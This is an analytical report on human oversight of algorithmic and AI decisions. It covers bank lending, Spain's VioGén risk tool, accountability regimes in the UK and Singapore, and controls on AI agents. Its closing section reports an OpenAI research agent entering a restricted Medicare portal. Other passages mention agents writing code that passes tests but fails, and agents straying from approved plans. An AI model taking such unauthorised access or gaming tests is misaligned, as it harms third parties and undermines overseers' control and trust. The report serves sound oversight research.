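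Review times are the easiest measure to collect, since the software already records them, and the PxDx case shows how revealing they can be. An officer whose reviews average six minutes might spend six minutes on each file, or eleven on half of them and one on the rest, so the auditor needs the full spread of times, along with an estimate of how long it takes to read the documents that matter. Comparing how many seeded errors officers catch at the start and end of a shift would show whether the workload is too heavy. The checklist sets a maximum quota per shift to prevent this.

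Staff and managers can improve every one of these figures without improving the oversight.

| Measure | How people can game it | What makes this harder |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | Overriding trivial cases to reach a target | Checking whether the overrides were right |
| Seeded errors caught | Planting easy errors, or tipping off colleagues | An outsider who designs and times the tests |
| Faults in a sample | Choosing or tidying the files beforehand | An auditor who draws the sample from a full, locked list |
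| Agreement between reviewers | Conferring, or copying the first answer | Hiding earlier answers and the AI's output |
| Review time | Leaving files open | Comparing times with documents opened and errors caught |
| Escalation time | Closing cases unsettled, or not escalating | Reading the answers, and seeding cases that need escalation |

The checklist suggests making override frequency a performance indicator. Tracking it is sensible, but setting a target is unwise because the right number of overrides depends on how many errors the AI makes, which changes with every update.

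### VioGén and the 95% figure

Spanish police use software called VioGén to assess the danger to women who report violence by a partner or former partner. An officer fills in a form with 35 risk indicators, and the software adds up the weighted answers and assigns a risk level, which determines how much protection the woman gets. The EDPS cites an external audit that found officers followed the system's recommendations in 95% of cases, as an example of what auditors should examine.

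The audit is *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) by Eticas, a Spanish organisation that examines algorithms. Eticas took the 95% figure from a 2014 work by Zurita Bayona rather than measuring it, and in one passage changes it to 95% of officers, which is a different claim. Officials supported the original figure in 2024, when they told The New York Times that police accepted the scores about 95% of the time, according to *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), The Star's reprint of the Times investigation.

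Officers nearly always accept the software's rating, so in practice it largely determines who gets police protection. But the acceptance rate doesn't show how many ratings were wrong, or how many of the wrong ones officers corrected. If 5% of the ratings were too low, the rest were right, and officers raised all of the low ones and no others, the acceptance rate would be 95% even though every error had been corrected.

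Two features of the system make the number even harder to interpret. Eticas explains that officers could raise a rating but not lower it, so the statistic counts officers who thought a rating was too high as agreeing with it. Officers also complete the form themselves, so some of their judgement goes in before the software produces a rating. An officer who is alarmed by a case may answer the questions in a way that leads to a higher rating.

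An auditor can also check outcomes. According to Interior Ministry figures reported by The Star, about 8% of women rated at negligible risk and 14% of those rated at low risk later reported further harm. These are not error rates, because some women correctly rated at low risk will still be harmed. The newspaper also found the ratings of 98 women who were later killed by partners or former partners. Of these, 55 (56%) had been rated at negligible or low risk, compared with 83% of women in active cases, so the ratings seem to have some predictive value. The comparison is rough, because the groups cover different periods and women with higher ratings received more protection. The ministry objects that some of the killings came more than a year after the first assessment or involved a different partner.

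An auditor can learn more about the review itself from individual cases. In January 2022 Lobna Hemid reported her husband for beating her with a piece of a wooden shoe rack. VioGén rated her at low risk and the police accepted the rating. Seven weeks later he killed her. Her neighbours, who had heard her scream, told the newspaper that the police never interviewed them. An auditor could check for this kind of failure by measuring how often officers look for evidence beyond the victim's own answers, especially when the rating is low.

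Officers can also err by changing the rating. del Pozo Pérez (2023) describes a 2020 judgment against the Interior Ministry in a case where the algorithm rated the risk as low and officers lowered the rating to "not appreciated" without further inquiries. In what appears to be the same case, The Star attributes the lowest rating to VioGén, and Eticas maintains that officers could not lower ratings at all. An auditor could settle who made the error only with a log that records the software's output separately from the officer's final rating.

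The rules have changed since the audit. Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025), in force since 30 June 2025, abolishes the "not appreciated" level, noting that some women rated at that level went on to suffer serious attacks. Officers still may not lower a rating, but they may raise it based on signs of danger that the form does not capture. If a case needs more protection than the officer can arrange, the officer must alert whoever controls the resources and record the alert in the system. An auditor can now count those alerts and check how many were answered.

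### Who audits, and with what access

Eticas first approached the ministry in 2018 and got a meeting only after a member of Congress helped. It offered a free, confidential audit from the inside, but the ministry never accepted. So in 2021 Eticas and the Ana Bella Foundation, which supports survivors, began what Eticas calls an adversarial audit, without access to the code or data. They interviewed 31 women, surveyed seven lawyers, and analysed public records of 126 killings in which the victim had previously gone to the police.

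More than 80% of the women described problems with the questionnaire, such as answering it in shock or finding the questions ambiguous, and 35% never learned their rating. The women came through the foundation's network, and Eticas accepts that such a small sample may not represent everyone. The problems with the questionnaire may still be the most useful finding for anyone assessing the officers' review, because an officer who checks a rating against incomplete answers will usually find that the two match.

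Eticas also points out that most studies of VioGén came from people who had helped to develop it or had ties to the ministry and police. They had access to the data but also a stake in the result. Internal auditors at a bank are in a similar position, since they can see every file but work for the same board as the lending department. An outside firm is more independent, but the bank pays its fee and decides what it sees. Outsiders such as Eticas are independent of the organisation but have to work from whatever is public. Regulators can have both access and independence where the law lets them inspect, but they can't examine every deployer.

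EDPS calls for regular external audits that examine staff as well as software, including whether reviewers have enough time and whether managers welcome disagreement with the system. It also draws on the legal scholar Johann Laux's proposals for "institutionalised distrust". These include rotating auditors so that they don't grow close to the organisation, and publishing the results of tests on reviewers. Auditors need the system log, the review records, a complete list of cases to sample from, and permission to plant test cases without warning line managers.

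An auditor who samples the wrong cases can mistake poor review for good review. With the recruitment tools that the ICO examined, an auditor who sampled only successful candidates would have found careful review and missed the rubber-stamped rejections.

Neither the ICO nor Eticas published a catch rate for reviewers, and there is even less evidence that review reduces harm. Spain's Interior Ministry credits VioGén with helping to cut repeat attacks from 40% of cases to about 15% since 2007. Without a comparison group, nobody can separate the software's effect from that of the officers who check it or of other changes in policing over those years. Eticas cites researchers who consider a control group impossible for legal, ethical and social reasons. A comparison between two forms of review, which Langer and colleagues suggest as a way to test oversight, would be easier to defend. Every woman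 would keep the protection she gets now, and specialists at a randomly chosen half of police stations would review the low ratings a second time.

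## Can someone answer for decisions that no person reviewed?

If an audit shows that a bank's credit officers miss most of the AI's mistakes, the bank can try to improve the review, or it can issue refusals without individual review and control the system in other ways. Supporters of individual review think a person who can change the outcome should look at every serious decision before it takes effect. Supporters of system-level accountability think an organisation or a named executive should answer for the whole system by limiting what the system may decide, monitoring the results and putting things right for people it harms. Neither side holds the AI responsible, but they disagree about whether an executive can answer for a refusal she never saw.

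### The case for individual review

Some harm is hard to repair, but a reviewer who reads the file before the decision takes effect can prevent it. An applicant who is refused a car loan and wins her appeal six weeks later may already have lost the job she needed the car for, and money is a poor substitute for a home or a medical treatment.

Monitoring also allows for some mistakes. If a bank refuses 4,800 people a month and accepts that 2% of refusals will be wrong, an error rate of 1.8% raises no alarm, even though about 86 people were wrongly refused a loan that month. To find any one of them, somebody has to open the file and read the employer's letter.

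Remedies mostly reach people who complain. Applicants who take a refusal as final never appear in the complaints figures, so an executive may see few appeals and conclude that the refusals are sound.

Another argument is that someone whose home or income is at stake may be owed the attention of a person who could be persuaded, even if that person decides no better than the software. UK law doesn't go this far, since the ICO expects human involvement in every decision only where an organisation wants to stay outside the rules on automated decisions.

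Supporters can answer the objection about cost by arguing that a bank that cannot afford to read its refusals is making more serious decisions than it can make properly. Some regulators have similar worries. Insurance Journal's *Bank CEOs' AI Obsession Collides With Warning From Watchdogs* (2026) reported that the European Banking Authority, which writes rules for EU banks, was meeting national authorities to make sure that bankers adequately oversee work that AI increasingly handles, including repetitive back-office tasks.

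### The case for system-level accountability

Executives already answer for decisions they did not see. A head of lending with 200 credit officers is responsible for how she trained and supervised them, but she isn't expected to read all their files. She also makes the most important choices, such as which system the bank buys and how many staff it employs. A rule that requires an officer to review every decision can leave the blame with the most junior person involved.

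The comparison with human staff has limits. A careless officer harms only her own applicants, while a faulty model makes the same mistake about everyone in the same position until somebody notices. An officer can also object to a bad instruction. But a model's repeated mistake is easier to undo than the separate misjudgements of 200 officers, because the bank can correct the data, rerun every affected application and write to the people it should have accepted.

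The other main argument is that reviewers have a patchy record of catching errors and discrimination. An officer with two minutes per case doesn't give applicants much of a hearing either. Applicants who want more attention could appeal to someone with time to read the file. The bank can also re-examine a random sample of refusals that nobody appealed, to find people who were wrongly refused.

Supporters of individual review reasonably reply that an executive responsible for nearly 60,000 refusals a year may in practice answer only for having had a policy, and not for any of the refusals.

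### Errors with a shared cause and errors without one

The answer depends largely on the kind of mistakes the system makes. Suppose a British bank gets 12,000 loan applications a month and normally refuses 40% of them. In January its data supplier stops updating the incomes of people who change jobs. These people make up 600 of the monthly applicants, and their refusal rate rises from 40% to 75%, which adds 210 wrongful refusals a month. Another 100 refusals a month are wrong for unrelated reasons, such as a debt that belongs to someone with the same name.

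Reading all 5,010 refusals at 12 minutes each would take about 1,000 hours a month. The alternative is a weekly report of refusal rates for different groups of applicants. The overall rate rises only from 40% to 41.75%, which could be mistaken for ordinary variation, but the rate for people who changed jobs rises by 35 percentage points. That increase should be obvious within a week, after about 50 extra refusals.

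| Arrangement | 210 monthly errors from the data fault | 100 monthly errors with separate causes |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers who catch 60% | 126 stopped | 60 stopped |
| Reviewers who catch 10% | 21 stopped | 10 stopped |
| Weekly monitoring by group | About 50 go out, then the bank can stop the rest | None stopped |

Monitoring is much better at catching the data fault, if somebody thought to track people who had changed jobs. Only a reviewer or an appeal can find the scattered errors. Reviewers' overrides can also reveal a pattern that nobody thought to measure, which is a good reason to keep reviewing some refusals even under system-level accountability.

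### The Senior Managers Regime

The UK already has a system for making named executives answer for what happens below them. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards found that top bankers had escaped blame by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. In response, the UK introduced the Senior Managers Regime, which began with banks in 2016 and now covers most financial firms. An executive who blames an opaque model is also claiming ignorance.

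Under the regime that Mills (2026) describes in *AI and the future of retail financial services*, firms divide responsibility for their business among senior managers, who need approval from the regulator. Each manager has a Statement of Responsibilities setting out what they are accountable for, and must take "reasonable steps" to prevent regulatory breaches in that area.

To penalise a manager for a breach by the firm, the regulator has to establish three things:

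- The firm broke a regulatory requirement.
- The manager was responsible for that part of the business at the time.
- The manager did not take the steps that someone in that position could reasonably have been expected to take to prevent the breach or stop it continuing.

A bad outcome is therefore not enough to hold the manager responsible, and she does not have to prove her innocence. The test also depends on what she knew or should have known at the time, so what became clear only later matters little.

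A case from 2018 suggests how the test might apply to AI bought from a supplier. TSB, a British bank, moved its customers to a new computer platform, and many could not use their accounts. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. He had not made sure that the bank got enough assurance that the supplier was ready. The regulator held him responsible for how he supervised the supplier, even though he had not written the software or looked at any customer's account.

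### The Mills Review

Sheldon Mills led a review of AI for the board of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how British financial firms treat their customers. His report, published in July 2026, drew on 140 written submissions and sets out five roles that a person can have as AI takes on more of the work. The lending examples below are illustrations, and the last column gives Mills's assessment.

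| Person's role | Division of work | Example in lending | Senior Managers Regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | The person uses AI as a tool | An officer asks for a summary of a payslip | Works effectively |
| Collaborator | Person and AI plan and act together | They work out together what the applicant can afford | Works effectively |
| Consultant | AI recommends, the person decides | AI recommends refusal and the officer decides | Works effectively, but may need real challenge |
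| Approver | AI prepares an action, the person authorises it | AI writes the refusal and the officer releases it | Increasingly complex |
| Observer | AI acts within limits, the person monitors | Refusals go out unread and a team watches the rates | Pressure point |

Mills concludes that the regime comes under pressure in the last two roles, though his chart labels only the observer a "pressure point". At the observer stage, he writes, accountability "remains clear but harder to exercise", because the manager may struggle to show that anybody had meaningful control. Opaque models make this worse, and so does drift, the gradual decline in a model's performance as the world changes. Better testing tools and more explainable models could relieve some of the pressure.

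The roles of consultant and approver are less distinct in practice than in the table. An officer who is formally a consultant but confirms almost every recommended refusal is acting as an approver at best, as were the hiring managers who barely looked at candidates marked red. The pressure may therefore start earlier than Mills expects, at firms that believe their staff still make the decisions.

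No firm that responded to the review wanted to change the regime, but several respondents asked for clearer guidance on what counts as reasonable steps. The firms' support is weak evidence that the regime protects customers, since firms aren't the ones seeking redress. Mills advises the FCA to clarify how the regime applies, but the FCA will decide whether to do so. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, the FCA plans no AI-specific rules but is developing guidance on good and poor practice.

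### Central banks and international bodies

Some financial regulators have moved towards system-level accountability. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, May 2026) reported that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, considered overall accountability more important than a human in the loop. They thought that checking individual outputs was inadequate for managing generative AI, and that firms should make somebody responsible for the integrity of the whole process. However, another version of the article names Iosco, the international body for securities regulators, instead of the FSB, so the article is better evidence of views at the Bank than at the FSB.

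The Financial Stability Board's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a non-binding draft published for consultation in June, is compatible with both positions. It suggests that human approval of every decision might suit cases where accuracy matters more than speed, such as health insurance claims. For loans, it gives the example of a right to appeal a refusal. It also says that boards may ban fully automated decisions in critical areas. Where machines do most of the monitoring, the draft states that institutions and individuals "retain ultimate accountability".

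Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, said in her June 2026 speech *Agents of change* that relying on a human in the loop for all agent actions was "unlikely to be realistic", as quoted in Banking Exchange's *Bank of England Warns AI Agents Could Need New Rules*. Her argument is persuasive for trading and payments, where a delay of seconds can matter, but much weaker for loan refusals, which can usually wait until the next day for a person to review them.

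The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) reports that industry participants shared her doubts and thought AI agents challenged the idea of a human in the loop. However, firms that want to deploy agents have an interest in saying so.

### Singapore's guidelines

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, issued its Guidelines on AI Risk Management on 7 October 2026. They apply to all financial institutions and every kind of AI. MAS expects clear accountability for AI risks and controls throughout a system's life, in proportion to the risk, according to Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026). CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) reported that an institution also remains accountable for AI that a third party built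 or runs for it. A Singaporean bank in TSB's position therefore could not pass responsibility to its supplier.

The requirements start in two stages, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology rules:

- Oversight and risk management systems: 7 October 2027
- Controls over the life of an AI system, and the staff and skills to run it: 7 October 2028

For a year, then, the guidelines will expect boards to oversee AI before the detailed controls apply.

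The draft guidelines that the Monetary Authority of Singapore released for consultation in November 2025 made boards and senior management responsible for their institution's AI risk framework, policies and culture, according to GRC Report's *Singapore Sets Out New Guidelines to Strengthen AI Risk Management*. The law firm Simmons & Simmons noted that boards would have heavier oversight duties where AI was part of the institution's business operations. These duties fall on the leadership as a group, whereas the UK regime makes one person responsible for each area. Singapore's separate guidelines on individual accountability have been in effect since 2021.

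MAS guidelines are not law, but MAS can consider how well an institution follows them when it assesses that institution's risk. The rules for AI agents are less settled. MAS plans to consult on further guidance in 2027 (Tan, 2026, *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector*). It has not committed to making its proposed runtime safeguards for agents compulsory, according to Fintech News Singapore.

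### After 630 wrongful refusals

Suppose the British bank had no weekly monitoring by group. It sent refusals automatically, which UK law allows if applicants are told and can ask for a person to intervene. The data fault ran for three months and caused 630 wrongful refusals before a debt charity noticed the pattern. The FCA now asks the head of lending what she did to prevent it.

The regulator would first have to show that the bank broke a rule, most likely the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. A bank has no general obligation to lend, so the wrongful refusals alone might not breach the Duty, but failing to check whether the system treated customers properly could.

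The head of lending can't show that anyone considered the 630 applicants. She has to defend her decisions about the system instead.

| What she needs to show | Weak evidence | Strong evidence |
|---|---|---|
| It was reasonable to send refusals unread | The supplier's accuracy figure | Tests on the bank's own applications, and written reasons for choosing which refusals to automate |
| The system had limits | A policy on responsible AI | A working rule that held back refusals if the income data was older than the applicant's job |
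| She would notice a fault | The overall monthly refusal rate | Weekly rates by group, with a set level for raising an alarm |
| She supervised the supplier | A clause in the contract | A duty to announce changes, and a fresh test after each one |
| She acted on warnings | Minutes that "note" a concern | The time she paused the refusals, and proof that they stopped |
| The bank repaired the harm | An invitation to complain | A list of everyone affected, with new decisions and compensation |

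In this case she has a problem in the third row. Mills wants firms to have controls that detect when a system moves outside its expected limits, and a weekly report would have cut wrongful refusals from 630 to about 50. Whether it was unreasonable not to have one depends on what she should have known. If credit managers had spent the previous year overturning refusals of people with new jobs, the bank had been warned about this group. If the supplier had changed its data without notice and there had been no earlier problems with such applicants, she has a better defence, though she would still have to explain why nobody tested the data.

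Correcting the mistake also takes work. Over the three months the bank refused 1,350 people who had recently changed jobs. Of these, 720 would have been refused anyway, but the bank has to rerun all 1,350 applications with the right incomes to find the other 630. Some of those 630 will have borrowed elsewhere at a higher rate. Someone who took a £5,000 loan at 30% instead of 9% pays about £87 more in interest in the first month, and a late offer from the bank doesn't refund that money.

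The head of lending can therefore answer for choosing to automate the refusals, and the bank can pay for the consequences. Neither can give an applicant a person's reasons for refusing her, because nobody considered her case. The bank can use its logs to explain why the software refused her, and then have somebody review her application properly.

### What would count as evidence

A bank could compare the two arrangements by randomly assigning refusals either to a reviewer with an ordinary workload or to automatic release with monitoring and an easy appeal. After two months, experts who did not know which arrangement applied would re-examine a sample from each group and count the wrongful refusals that nobody had corrected. If the true rates were 4% and 6%, the experts would need to sample about 1,900 refusals from each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

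A lower figure under individual review would support that approach, especially if most of the remaining errors in the automatic group affected people who had never appealed. The opposite result would support system-level accountability. But a two-month trial could underrate monitoring, because a fault like the one in January may happen only once in several years. The bank could allow for this by planting a data fault in a copy of the system and timing how long each arrangement takes to find it.

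The case for system-level accountability also needs evidence that executives are held responsible for the systems they oversee. Fines or bans for managers who neglected an automated system would help show this, and so would examples of managers pausing a profitable system because they feared a penalty. If regulators investigated several serious failures and always found that the executives' paperwork counted as reasonable steps, supporters of individual review could argue strongly that the responsibility was nominal.

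No trial can settle whether people are owed a hearing regardless of the error rate. The claim that they are is easier to accept for a decision to take a child into care than for a refused consumer loan, which another bank may grant the next day. But Mills warns that lenders using similar models could withdraw from the same groups of customers together, in which case the other bank may also refuse the loan.

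## What changes when AI agents act on their own?

AI agents carry out multi-step tasks by taking actions such as sending messages or running code. Their work is harder to check afterwards than a single decision, such as refusing a loan. A bank that discovers a fault can list the affected applicants and rerun their cases, but one agent task can involve hundreds of actions, some of which change the files a reviewer would need.

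### How small actions add up

Suppose a bank has an agent keep applicants' income records up to date. Two of the bank's customers are named Maria Keller. One earns €1,900 a month and has just emailed a payslip. The other earns €3,400 a month and has applied for a loan.

1. The agent matches the payslip to the wrong Maria Keller, the one applying for a loan.
2. It changes her income from €3,400 to €1,900.
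3. It now finds two records with the same name and the same income, and treats one as a duplicate.
4. It merges them and deletes the record of the customer who sent the payslip.
5. It asks a second agent to rescore the loan application, and that agent sends a refusal.

An employee who approves each change sees two requests that look routine, one to update an income from a payslip and then one to remove a duplicate. The original mistake is the match, which changes no data and so would probably need no approval. A credit officer who later checks the refusal finds a payslip that agrees with the income on file and no sign that the bank ever had two customers called Maria Keller.

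Even rare mistakes add up over a long task. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, its errors are independent and nothing corrects them, it will complete a 15-step task without an error only 86% of the time. Asking a person to approve every step is impractical. At 400 applications a day with 15 steps each, reviewers would face 6,000 requests, which would take 33 hours a day at 20 seconds per request.

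Agents that work together can also fail in ways that none of them would alone. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), gives the example of a customer support agent that offers refunds to settle complaints while a revenue protection agent blocks them. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), a guide for companies, warns that a group of agents can breach a policy even if each one is certified.

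### How often people say yes

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, normally asks the user before it runs a command or edits a file. In *Claude Code auto mode* (2026), the company reported that users approve 93% of these requests. Most of the requests are probably harmless, so this figure, like a low override rate, doesn't prove that users are careless. But someone who approves almost every request has little reason to read the next one closely, a problem developers call approval fatigue.

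Many users turn off approval requests altogether. Another Anthropic study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), found that new users let Claude Code act without asking in about 20% of sessions, and highly experienced users in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They may have deliberately moved from approving each action to watching and stepping in, though the figures don't show whether they stepped in at the right moments.

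Interviews suggest that approval is only a small part of how skilled users control agents. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) spoke to 17 developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. The developers set limits before giving an agent a task, planned the work with it, watched it run and reviewed the result. They also took shortcuts, such as assuming that code was correct if it passed its tests, although agents sometimes write code that passes its tests and still doesn't work. Most of the developers used agents daily and had years of programming experience, so less experienced users probably find oversight harder.

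### Does oversight wear down the overseer?

In their position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that current agents damage the abilities people need to oversee them. They start with the user's double role, such as that of a developer who wants to finish a piece of software and also has to supervise the agent writing it. To judge one of the agent's requests properly, she needs to know its plan, what it has already done and what the requested action might set off. The agent produces this information faster than she can read it, so she falls back on quick judgements, such as trusting an explanation because it is fluent.

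A person who oversees an AI agent does less of the work herself over time and loses practice. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this "irony of automation" in 1983: the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails.

The paper adds that poor oversight could make the agents worse. Developers often treat a user's approval as a sign that the agent did well. If tired users approve confident summaries that are easy to skim, and developers train the next version on those approvals, it will produce more such summaries, even if nobody intends it. The paper presents this as a risk and doesn't show that it has happened to any particular agent.

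The evidence is stronger for fatigue than for lasting damage. Developers' accounts of tedium and inattention support the claim about fatigue, as does older research on automation. For lasting damage, Mitchell and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who wrote essays with a language model showed reduced brain connectivity, but writing an essay is different from supervising an agent, and brain connectivity is a poor measure of how many errors a person misses. Their evidence on how developers oversee agents comes largely from the interview study by Dhanorkar and colleagues, which shares an author with their paper.

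Medicine offers a better measurement of lost skill. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced AI to help doctors find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In colonoscopies done without the AI, doctors found adenomas in 28% of patients before it was introduced and 22% afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes at the centres may explain part of the fall. A similar test of developers would measure how many planted errors the same people catch before and after several months of supervising agents.

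One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent acts and the user has to keep up. The difference is real, but experienced Claude Code users interrupt the agent more often than less experienced users do, which gives the objection some support. Mitchell and colleagues partly accept a second objection, that better tools will solve the problem, but no interface can replace rest for a tired reviewer. A third objection is that better-aligned agents will make oversight unnecessary. They answer that nobody has demonstrated such agents, and that training on users' ratings relies on the same tired judgement.

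Mitchell and colleagues propose remedies for both developers and deployers. Developers can group related actions so that the user reviews them together, and can add a question at risky moments, such as "what assumption does this approval rest on?" Deployers can rotate reviewers, enforce breaks and have staff regularly do the underlying work without AI. They can also give a reviewer who misses a planted error a break or retraining. The person who approves an action should not benefit from it. The authors also propose checking whether an agent's summaries become more confidently worded or easier to skim as its reviewer tires.

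Monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and users may dislike systems that make them think harder. The bank also has to cut the number of requests before it makes the remaining ones more demanding, because attaching a probing question to each of 6,000 requests would only add to the reviewers' fatigue.

### Limits set in advance

The most reliable way to reduce approval requests is to make dangerous actions impossible. IMDA prefers limits enforced by the surrounding software over prompt instructions, which an agent may bypass or "forget". If the bank's agent has no permission to delete customer records, reviewers don't have to look for a bad deletion among many good ones.

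One of the guidance's case studies shows how narrow such permission can be. Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data privacy company, uses an agent to run its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director issues an authorisation that specifies which employee records the agent may use, which expense claims are allowed and the maximum total transfer. Secure hardware blocks anything outside those terms and logs the attempt. The limit on the total matters because a limit of €1,000 per payment would not stop an agent from making 500 payments of €900. But the agent can still make mistakes within the limit, such as paying the right amount to the wrong person.

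### Approval for actions that are hard to undo

IMDA recommends human approval for high-stakes actions, irreversible actions and unusual behaviour, and lets users add their own conditions, such as requiring approval for any purchase above a certain amount. The bank can use the escalation threshold for loan reviews to help decide which actions need approval, as long as it counts the harm the whole task could do as well as the harm from a single step.

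At Dayos, a company that automates office work, an AI agent handles 60% of internal IT requests without an engineer, diagnoses another 30% but needs an engineer's approval to act, and doesn't touch the remaining 10%, which include security changes. A reviewer regularly audits a selection of the automated cases. Dayos justifies automating password resets and access requests by saying they are fully reversible. That is doubtful, because withdrawing an intruder's access doesn't take back what the intruder has already read.

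How long an approval lasts also matters. CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese technology company Tencent, needs no approval to read files. Approval to edit them lasts for one session, while approval to run a command can be permanent within a project. CodeBuddy can ask again if an approved command later includes a suspicious extra instruction. Without that check, a user's approval to download a web page might also cover whatever somebody later added to the end of the command.

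### Reviewing the plan

A user can also review an agent's plan before it starts, which replaces dozens of small approvals with one decision that deserves some thought. IMDA suggests letting the user edit the plan as well as accept or reject it. But the agent may not follow the plan, and experienced developers tend to treat it as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent will do, according to Mitchell and colleagues. The software should therefore pause the agent if it departs from the plan.

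Even if an agent follows a plan exactly, it can make a mistake that nobody could foresee from reading the plan. "Match payslips to customers, update incomes, remove duplicates" is a sensible plan for the bank, but the employee can't tell from it that the agent will confuse two people. The employee could improve the plan by requiring a match on date of birth as well as name.

### Letting another model check first

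A second AI model can check each action and send only the doubtful ones to a person. Anthropic built this into Claude Code's auto mode. In Anthropic's tests, the checker wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed about nine (17%) of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted. The checker passes control to the user after blocking three actions in a row or 20 in one session.

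Catching 83% of such actions is a large gain for a user who had turned approval off, but it could be worse than what someone achieved by reading every request carefully. A checker may also miss the same problems as the agent. In the Keller case, a checker that saw only the two matching records would probably approve the deletion too.

IMDA recommends refusing an action by default if the person the checker sends the case to doesn't answer, or if no approval policy covers the action. This is sensible for a deletion or a payment, but less suitable for an agent that manages something already in motion, such as a delivery fleet, where doing nothing can also cause harm.

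### Logs the agent cannot change

The log of an agent's work has to record each action, who or what authorised it, and on whose behalf the agent was acting. IMDA recommends giving every agent its own verifiable identity and tying it to a person, a department or a supervising agent. If the supervisor is another agent, the bank should be able to follow the chain to a person. The guidance also calls for logs that prevent anyone from deleting records of an agent's failures.

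The bank's log should store the old value whenever the agent changes a record. An auditor could then see that Maria Keller's income was €3,400 before the agent read the payslip, and could restore the deleted customer's record.

Large companies appear to be settling on similar controls. In comments published by the Financial Stability Board, JPMorganChase listed limited access, traceable actions, escalation for higher-risk actions, human override and clear human accountability among the practices it has identified for agents. The list shows what one bank considers necessary, but doesn't measure how well the controls work.

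### Three frameworks compared

The IMDA framework advises organisations on their use of agents in general. Singapore's government launched it at Davos in January 2026 (MDDI, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026), and IMDA revised it in May after feedback from more than 60 companies.

The World Economic Forum's guide, also from May, proposes an Agent Capability and Authorization Profile for each deployment. Each profile covers one workflow, so an agent used in two workflows needs two profiles. The profile sets out what the agent may do, who owns it, what evidence supports its release and when the organisation must authorise it again.

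MAS, Singapore's financial regulator, published Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR) with financial firms on 3 July 2026, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS publishes white paper on safeguards for AI agents in finance* (2026). SAFR places checkpoints between every decision an AI agent makes and its execution, according to Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents*. At the checkpoint, the system allows the action, allows it but flags it, rejects it, or sends it to a person, Fintech News Singapore reported.

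| | IMDA framework | World Economic Forum profile | SAFR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves | People approve high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions | Named owners approve the deployment; supervisors check consequential actions | Automated checks decide, or send the action to a person |
| What is recorded | Actions, agent identity and delegated authority | Permissions, evidence, incidents, changes and sign-offs | The intended action and the decision on it, before execution |
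| Who answers | The deploying organisation and the people who oversee the agent | The deployment owner, for outcomes in that workflow | The financial institution, under separate MAS guidelines |

The three frameworks would catch the Keller error at different points. IMDA's framework would require approval for the permanent deletion, but the approver might still see only a duplicate. SAFR would record the deletion before it happened and could block it if someone had written a rule protecting customers with recent activity.

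A useful rule from the World Economic Forum is that when one agent calls another, the second may do only what both have permission to do. The bank's income agent has no authority to refuse loans, so the agent it calls could rescore Maria Keller's application but not send the refusal. This would stop the harm even if nobody noticed the wrong match. It also prevents an agent from getting around its own limits by calling one with broader permissions.

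The profile is also the clearest about accountability, because it makes the deployment owner accountable for outcomes while other people handle risk, engineering and supervision. IMDA divides responsibilities among leaders, product teams, security teams and users, which is realistic but makes it easier for each group to rely on the others. An executive who has to show she took reasonable steps would find a signed profile more useful than a general policy.

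None of the three frameworks is a law. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) notes that SAFR does not even set out what the regulator expects of firms. There is also little evidence of how well the frameworks work. Chaturvedi and colleagues found that researchers had argued for most accountability mechanisms for language models without measuring their effects, and the company case studies in IMDA's framework have a similar weakness. Dayos, for example, reports saving $121,000 a year in licensing costs but does not report how often its agent was wrong.

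### The Medicare portal

An agent can also harm people who never agreed to deal with it. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI research model entered a restricted statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI told Services Australia, the responsible agency, 84 days later, on 10 September, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026).

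*OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reported that the agent had accessed both public and non-public files. OpenAI's own review found no evidence that the agent had reached individual patients' records. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026) reported that the incident had potentially compromised three other government systems, and that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese had complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the late disclosure. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) describes emails and texts showing that some of the delay was on the government's side.

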